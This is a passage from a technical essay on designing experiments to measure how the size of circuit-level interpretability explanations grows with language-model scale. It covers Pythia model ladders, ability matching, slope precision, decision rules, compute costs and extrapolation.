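Gemma 3 is a poor choice for separating the effect of parameter count from the effect of training data. Google trained the 270M model on 6 trillion tokens, the 1B model on 2 trillion and the 27B model on 14 trillion, so the amount of data neither stays constant nor rises steadily with size.

### Training a small ladder

A team that trains its own models can change one dimension at a time. One possible design has two series, with eight heads per layer throughout:

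- **Width:** eight layers, with widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The layers contain 6, 25, 101 and 403 million parameters.
- **Depth:** a width of 1,024, with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers. The layers contain 25, 50, 101, 201 and 403 million parameters.

The series share a model at 101 million parameters, so there are eight models. They include pairs with equal parameter counts but different shapes, at 25 and 403 million. If the two models in a pair have circuits of very different sizes, a single exponent for "model size" isn't enough.

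In the width series, keeping the number of heads constant keeps the head-level graph at 2,413 edges by Pythia's rules. If each head instead stays 64 channels wide and wider models get more heads, the graph grows from 781 edges to 31,021. Developers often add heads as they widen a model, so this version is also worth training as a separate series. In the depth series, the graph grows from 118 edges to 40,753, and no choice of heads can prevent a large increase.

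Each model could train on 20 billion tokens, twice the upper end of the range in which Pythia's circuits usually form. Not counting the embeddings, training all eight models would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula 6 × P × D, or about 200 GPU-hours at 200 trillion operations per second. This is far less than the 45,000 GPU-hours estimated earlier for a full set of searches on one 13-billion-parameter model.

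These models are small, though, and a result up to 403 million parameters may not hold at 10 billion. The best plan is to use this ladder to find out whether width or depth determines explanation size, then check the prediction on Pythia-1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. Gemstones is also worth looking at before training anything. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released this suite of models in 2025 for studying scaling laws with more than one variable.

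### Matching the models' ability

A model that can't do a task has no circuit for it, and one that does it badly may have only part of a circuit. Differences in ability can therefore easily look like differences in architecture or scale. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example from a comparison of Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B, which doesn't use attention. The study trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. At first, the probe scored near chance on one Pythia run and 0.81 on a Mamba run, but the runs differed in how well they did the task. When all of them had a task accuracy of at least 98.6%, the probe scored 0.84–0.86 on Pythia and 0.85–0.87 on Mamba, and the apparent effect of architecture disappeared.

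Matching models on accuracy may not be enough when comparing their circuits. In Venkatesh's IOI experiment, all three Pythia models give the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one on average, but the average difference rises from 0.29 in Pythia-160M to 0.55 in Pythia-6.9B. A relative faithfulness target would therefore require the larger model's circuit to produce a larger logit difference, so experimenters should match the models on the faithfulness metric as well as on accuracy.

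Researchers could, for example, require every model to have at least 95% accuracy and an average logit difference within 20% of the others'. If the models don't meet this standard on the full set of prompts, they may meet it on a subset. The subset has to be the same for every model, because selecting prompts separately for each model can itself create a trend, as the factual recall results showed. But prompts that a small model handles well tend to be easy, so results from the subset apply only to easy prompts.

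This requirement removes much of the available range. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-12B, the number of non-embedding parameters increases about 600-fold. Because Pythia-70M never learns IOI, an IOI experiment has to start at Pythia-160M, which reduces the range to 133-fold. In PolyPythias, only the 160M and 410M models are likely to be usable, and they differ by a factor of 3.6.

Runs of the same size also need to be matched. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how models that differed only in their random seed answered multiple-choice questions. At the end of training, agreement beyond chance was only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though overall accuracy was generally similar. Two runs with equal scores can therefore succeed on different prompts.

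### Three sets of tasks

Choosing only tasks that small models can do would also leave out harder tasks, which Tigges and colleagues warn may show different trends because they allow a greater variety of algorithms. Using three sets of tasks would help address this.

**Tasks that every model has mastered** give the widest range of sizes and the fairest comparison. Good candidates are IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns, because all the Pythia models in Tigges and colleagues' comparison except the smallest eventually reach about the same level on them. Literal sequence copying is another, because the four larger models in Makou and colleagues' study do it almost perfectly.

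An experiment can use one task at several levels of difficulty, such as closing one to four parentheses or adding numbers with more and more digits, and measure each model on the levels it has mastered. If explanation size grows faster with scale on harder tasks, a flat result on easy tasks is weak evidence about the abilities that only large models have.

The difficulty levels should be compared on the same models. Suppose the exponent is 0.1 for the easiest level, measured on all six models of a ladder, and 0.3 for the hardest, which only the three largest can do. If the easiest level also has an exponent of 0.3 on those three models, the difference comes from the choice of models rather than from difficulty.

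**Synthetic tasks with a known shortest algorithm.** An experimenter can design a task whose shortest algorithm is known, such as looking up the value paired with a key, and mix examples into every model's training data. The minimum number of steps is the same for every model size, so if the circuit grows, the growth comes from how the model does the task.

Such tasks leave the model free to find its own solution, unlike the planted circuits used to calibrate a search. The model may memorise the examples or use a longer procedure, so the test prompts should contain new combinations of keys and values. The shortest program also does not always correspond to the smallest circuit, because some simple operations take several layers of a transformer.

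### The same algorithm with more parts

A larger model can use the same algorithm as a smaller one and still have a larger circuit, possibly because several copies of a head split the same task. If twelve name-mover heads do what four do in the smaller model, a person still has only one kind of head to understand.

The heads that perform a task can also change during training. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues saw one name-mover head stop copying names after about 30 billion tokens, though the model's performance held up. The main head for finding the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function late in training, just as another head took it on. A circuit measured at a single checkpoint during such a change may include both heads. Measuring the circuit at the last few checkpoints and taking the median would reduce this risk.

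A circuit can also grow by gaining special-case rules. A small model might use one general rule for IOI, while a larger one adds a shortcut for common phrases or for a particular order of names. Each addition may improve the model's predictions only slightly, but a strict faithfulness target could require the circuit to include it. These rules do add to what a person must understand, because each needs its own explanation.

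Some parts of a model may have no function. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) writes out the whole algorithm of a small two-layer transformer and finds two attention heads that the model doesn't use. Ablating either one changes the loss by less than 0.0001, although their weights are about as large as those of working heads. A count based on weight size would include these heads, while a search based on ablation should leave them out.

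Ablation can help distinguish copies from special cases. The experimenter removes the parts of the larger model's circuit that have no counterpart in the smaller model's circuit, then measures performance on each prompt. If the removed parts are copies that split the same work, performance should fall a little on every prompt, and strengthening the remaining copies should restore it. If they are special-case rules, performance should fall mainly on one kind of prompt, and strengthening other parts shouldn't restore it.

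## How many models are needed and which results would decide the question

With the unit, the faithfulness target, the search method and the models settled, the experiment could run in this order:

1. Publish the models, the behaviours, the decision rules and the level of ability that a model needs to be included.
2. Search for each circuit five times with each method, and record the smallest one at every faithfulness target.
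3. Average the logarithms of the sizes over behaviours and training runs, so that each model size has one value.
4. Fit a straight line to these values against ln N, leaving out the largest model.
5. Publish a prediction for the largest model, measure its circuits, and fit the line again with every model included.

The precision of the slope b depends on how far the explanation sizes scatter around the line and how wide a range of N the models cover.

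### The precision of three designs

The standard error of the slope is

σ / √Σ(ln N − mean)²

where σ is the scatter (the typical distance of ln S from the line) and "mean" is the average of ln N over the models. Makou and colleagues' copying circuits have a σ of about 0.76, so their sizes are typically off the line by a factor of about 2.1. With a σ of 0.3, the factor would be 1.35.

A 95% interval extends t standard errors on each side of the estimate. With fewer models, t is larger because a few points give a poor estimate of σ. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates intervals this way for exponents fitted to five model sizes.

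| Design | Sum of squares | t | Interval if σ = 0.76 | Interval if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Pythia models, 70M to 1.4B | 6.2 | 3.18 | ±0.97 | ±0.38 |
| Seven Pythia models, 160M to 12B | 13.9 | 2.57 | ±0.52 | ±0.21 |
| Eight evenly spaced models over a thousandfold range | 40.9 | 2.45 | ±0.29 | ±0.11 |

These figures use total parameter counts. Excluding embeddings widens the size range of the seven Pythia models and narrows their intervals to ±0.47 and ±0.18. With total counts, dropping the oddly shaped Pythia-1B widens the intervals only slightly, to ±0.57 and ±0.23, because that model lies near the middle of the range.

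Widening the range of model sizes helps more than adding models within the same range. With the same scatter, 16 evenly spaced models over a hundredfold range match the precision of eight over a thousandfold range. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, likewise expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many nearby ones.

Measurement errors in the smallest and largest models distort the estimate of the exponent b the most. On the eight-model ladder, doubling the measured circuit size in the largest model would raise b by 0.06, while doubling it in one of the two middle models would change b by less than 0.01. Extra searches and training runs are therefore most useful at the two ends of the range.

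The usual advice on scaling laws mostly concerns a model's loss, and some of it does not carry over to circuit size. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers, advises against fitting a line to logarithms because this exaggerates errors at small values. That is less of a problem for circuit sizes, whose errors are mostly multiplicative. For example, moving to a neighbouring ACDC threshold changes a circuit's size by some factor rather than by a fixed number of edges, so the error on a logarithmic scale is about the same for small and large circuits.

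### Reducing the scatter

A σ of 0.3 looks achievable on a ladder with a regular shape. Fitting Makou and colleagues' five edge counts against graph size instead of parameter count lowers σ from 0.76 to about 0.25, so Pythia's irregular shape probably accounts for much of the scatter.

Some interpretability counts follow a power law closely. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counted neurons that models from different families have in common. The fitted exponents were below 1, with R² values around 0.99, compared with 0.30 for the copying circuits. With five model sizes, an R² of 0.99 would give an interval of about ±18% of the exponent, or ±0.09 for an exponent of 0.5. But that count covers a whole model, so irregularities can average out, which they don't in a single circuit.

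Measuring more behaviours removes only part of the scatter. If Pythia-410M happens to spread all its computations over unusually many heads, all its circuits will be too large, and averaging 20 of them will not correct the error. Retraining the model from a different random seed shows whether the cause was chance, but it does not correct an effect of the model's shape, which every run shares.

As an invented example, suppose the variance of 0.58 (0.76 squared) has three parts: 0.29 from differences between behaviours, 0.20 from random variation between training runs, and 0.09 from the model's shape. The table shows what remains of σ.

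| | One training run per size | Five training runs per size |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 20 behaviours | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Even with unlimited behaviours and runs, σ would not fall below 0.3 unless the experimenter also made the shapes more regular.

Nobody has measured these parts for circuit size. PolyPythias includes ten runs each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which would allow a pilot study of the second part. Ten runs are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within a factor of about 1.8. Three runs are far too few, because the true standard deviation could be six times the estimate.

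Repeated runs are common in research on scaling. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trained every model five times and averaged the predictions. It also summarises Choshen and colleagues (2024), who found that several small models can give a better estimate than one large model because runs vary. They also recommend using intermediate checkpoints, but these add no new model sizes.

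An experimenter with a fixed amount of compute should train more small models than large ones. If the compute per run is proportional to N, training luck affects b least when the smallest model in a thousandfold range of sizes gets about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) as many runs as the largest. In practice, that might mean three runs of the largest model and as many of the smallest as the remaining compute allows. Lourie and colleagues work through a similar problem, dividing compute for tuning runs among four sizes, and their solution gives the largest size only a few runs but most of the compute.

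Teams that train their own series of models should also tune the smallest ones carefully. Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings and found that only 7.9% came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 settings per size they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They measured loss, not circuits, but if the smallest model is badly trained, it could easily have an unusual circuit, which would strongly influence b.

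### Decision rules

The experimenter should decide what each result would mean before seeing any of them. One possible set of rules is:

| 95% interval for b | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely below −0.1 | Explanations shrink |
| Entirely between −0.1 and 0.1 | No material growth |
| Entirely between 0.1 and 0.9 | Growth slower than proportional |
| Entirely above 0.9 | Growth proportional or faster |
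| Anything else | Undecided |

The boundaries are a matter of judgement. With an exponent of 0.1, explanations grow to less than twice their size between 1.4 billion and 1 trillion parameters, which would make little difference to a reader.

The rules apply directly to counts of units. For description length, the experimenter first subtracts from the measured exponent the one expected of a circuit whose parts stay the same, which is 0.5 or about a third, depending on how the models grow.

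By these rules, Makou and colleagues' data do not decide the question, since the interval for the exponent runs from about −0.6 to 1.3. Seven Pythia models with the same scatter would do little better, because their interval would be about 1.05 wide, too wide to fit between 0.1 and 0.9. If the scatter (σ) fell to 0.3 and the true exponent were 0.35, the seven models would have roughly a 70% chance of showing that growth is slower than proportional, and the eight-model ladder would almost certainly show it.

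"No material growth" is much harder to establish. With a σ of 0.3, even the eight-model ladder would have an interval slightly wider than the permitted band. An 80% chance of reaching this verdict when b is zero requires either eight models with a σ of about 0.17 or about 24 with a σ of 0.3, across a thousandfold range in both cases. Exactly proportional growth is nearly as hard to confirm, because an exponent of 1 is only 0.1 above the boundary.

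For comparison, *DataDecide* (2025) used between 3 and 14 model sizes to fit its laws for predicting accuracy, and 3 was the minimum its formulas allowed. A fit to so few sizes is possible but can be far too imprecise for these rules.

An inconclusive result can still be useful. For example, an interval from 0.3 to 1.1 rules out a constant explanation size, although it does not show whether the size grows less than proportionally with the network. The experiment's report should therefore always give the interval along with the verdict.

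### When the measurements disagree

A general verdict should hold at every faithfulness target, for both the number of units and the description length, and for every search method. Requiring all of these measurements to agree does not raise the risk of a false verdict, because they would all have to be wrong. Choosing the most convenient measurement after seeing the results would raise that risk. If some measurements support a verdict and others are undecided, the overall result is undecided.

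Two clear but different verdicts call for a narrower conclusion, which depends on where they differ:

- **Faithfulness targets.** If circuits stay constant at 80% but grow at 95%, the conclusion should name the target.
- **Size measures.** If the adjusted description length grows but the number of units doesn't, the conclusion should say that the growth is inside the units.
- **Search methods.** A disagreement here says nothing reliable about the models, so the experimenter should use planted circuits to correct b for overshoot.

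Correcting for overshoot also widens the interval. If b has an interval of ±0.21 and the overshoot exponent has one of ±0.15, the corrected exponent has an interval of about ±0.26, which could change a verdict back to "undecided".

### One line for several behaviours

Researchers should first fit each behaviour separately, because a pooled exponent may not describe any of them. If two behaviours have an exponent of 0 and two have 0.6, the average of 0.3 is wrong for all four.

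The average exponent can also badly underestimate how fast the circuits' total size grows. Suppose ten circuits are the same size in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and nine have b = 0 while one has b = 1. If all ten grew with the average exponent of 0.1, their total size would almost double by 1 trillion parameters. It would instead become about 72 times as large, because one circuit grows about 700-fold.

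A pooled fit is still useful for estimating the typical exponent, provided that the analysis counts each model, rather than each circuit, as one independent observation. Five behaviours in seven models give 35 circuit sizes, and treating these as independent would shrink the interval from ±0.52 to about ±0.19. If most of the scatter comes from peculiarities of the models that affect every behaviour, the correct interval is close to ±0.52. Averaging over behaviours within each model before fitting the line avoids reporting too narrow an interval.

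### Bends in the trend

Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes assumes that b is the same at every size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the residuals, the distances of the points from the fitted curve. If the residuals follow a pattern, the fitted law may miss a change of regime.

Such a bend would appear if part of the circuit stayed the same size as models grew. For example, a circuit might have 400 edges that every model needs, plus 10 more for each 100 million parameters.

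| Parameters | Edges | b since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 410 | – |
| 1 billion | 500 | 0.09 |
| 10 billion | 1,400 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 10,400 | 0.87 |

A line fitted to the first three models has an exponent of 0.27 and predicts about 4,200 edges at 1 trillion parameters, whereas the true number would be 100,400. The residuals would be a sign that the line may be wrong, since the middle model lies below it and the other two above it.

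With realistic scatter, an experimenter using a short ladder would detect only the sharpest bends. If the experimenter fits separate lines to the lower and upper halves of the eight-model ladder, the difference between the two slopes has an interval of about ±0.53, even with a σ of 0.3.

Researchers often drop small models that don't follow the trend. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* left out its three smallest sizes for this reason, and *DataDecide* tried fits without its smallest models. For circuits, models should be excluded based on their ability at the task, not on how well they fit the trend. This choice can change the conclusion, since leaving out Pythia-70M was enough to remove the growth in the copying circuits.

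*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* checked 24 published designs and found that 13 varied the number of tokens per parameter too little to separate the effects of parameters and data. Adding intermediate ratios helps little, so two or three widely separated ratios are a reasonable choice.

### What it would cost

Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours on 75 circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, or roughly 10 GPU-hours per circuit. About 289 of the total went to testing thresholds. The table scales this compute up by the number of edges and parameters, as ACDC requires, to estimate roughly how much five behaviours would need with five searches each.

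| Models | Edges in the graph | Cost per circuit compared with Pythia-1.4B | GPU-hours for 25 circuits per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 160M to 1.4B | 10,009 to 80,581 | 1 or less | 1,000 in total |
| Pythia-2.8B | 542,257 | 13 times | 3,400 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 542,257 | 33 times | 8,300 |
| Pythia-12B | 1,061,983 | 113 times | 28,000 |

The total is about 41,000 GPU-hours, or around $80,000 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. It could easily be several times higher, because the 10-hour average includes models much smaller than Pythia-1.4B, and Makou and colleagues used fewer prompts on their largest model. A second search method would also increase the total.

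Pythia-12B accounts for about two thirds of the total. Leaving it out widens the interval at a σ of 0.3 from ±0.21 to ±0.28. Tigges and colleagues left out Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B to save compute, but they were searching every checkpoint. An experiment on final models would need far fewer searches.

Training a new series of models may take less compute than searching them for explanations. Eight models from 10 million to 10 billion parameters, each trained once on 20 billion tokens, would take about 2,700 GPU-hours at 200 trillion operations per second per GPU. The smallest could do only simple tasks such as copying, so a series in which every model can do indirect object identification (IOI) would have to reach well over 100 billion parameters to span a thousandfold range of sizes.

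### Predicting much larger models

A precise exponent is mainly useful for estimating how large explanations would be in models too expensive to study. From 1.4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, an explanation would become about 10 times larger if b = 0.35 and about 700 times larger if b = 1. Pythia-1.4B's copying circuit of 2,095 edges would grow to about 21,000 edges in the first case and 1.5 million in the second.

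*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that uncertainty in the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to its logarithmic distance from the measured models. If the exponent is estimated at 0.35, the existing five-model interval allows explanation size to be from a sixtieth of its present value to almost 6,000 times that value. Seven Pythia models with a σ of 0.3 would narrow the range to 2.5–40 times the present value. The eight-model ladder would give a range of 5–21 times.

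A sceptic can object that these ranges are valid only if the line stays straight, and that no series of small models can show that it does. Models with a trillion parameters may use different architectures and training methods, and they have abilities that small models lack. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely cover, and most of the papers they surveyed did not meaningfully validate their laws.

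Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to independent sets of training runs at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged when extrapolated, because each gave a different estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach. When they compared two transformer designs, which one they predicted would eventually do better depended on whether they assumed that both had the same lowest loss.

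The best available way to test the extrapolation is to predict the result for the largest model before measuring it. In the example with the 400-edge core, someone who had measured only the two smallest models would have predicted about 610 edges for the 10-billion-parameter model, which has 1,400. Guide Labs made a similar comparison for its four interpretability measures on an 8-billion-parameter model. Three came close to the predictions, and the fourth was better than predicted.

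This test is needed even when a law fits small models closely. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) found that a law could have a low error on cheap training runs and still fail on expensive ones. Adding cheap runs could even make its predictions worse. *Skaling* (2026) held out 112 of the most expensive runs in a large dataset and found that the accuracy of the predictions depended on the formula. The error of one standard formula also varied with the number of tokens per parameter, which was not visible in the overall average.

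The held-out model must be much larger than the others. Pythia-12B has only 1.7 times as many parameters as Pythia-6.9B, so the sizes predicted by constant explanation size and by proportional growth differ only by a factor of 1.7. With a σ of 0.3, a prediction from the six smaller models would be uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, and almost any result would be consistent with it. If the held-out model were ten times as large as the largest model in the eight-model ladder, the two hypotheses would differ by a factor of 10 and the prediction would be uncertain by a factor of 2.8, so the test could rule out at least one hypothesis.

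A correct prediction for a model ten times larger makes extrapolating by another factor of ten more believable, but a model with 1 trillion parameters is about 80 times larger than Pythia-12B. Researchers could test an extrapolation of that size by fitting the law to models of up to 150 million parameters and predicting the circuits of Pythia-12B. This would work only for copying and other tasks simple enough for the smallest models, which rules out IOI. Even if the prediction were correct, the trend could still change above 12 billion parameters, so any figure for a trillion-parameter model should be reported as conditional on the trend continuing.
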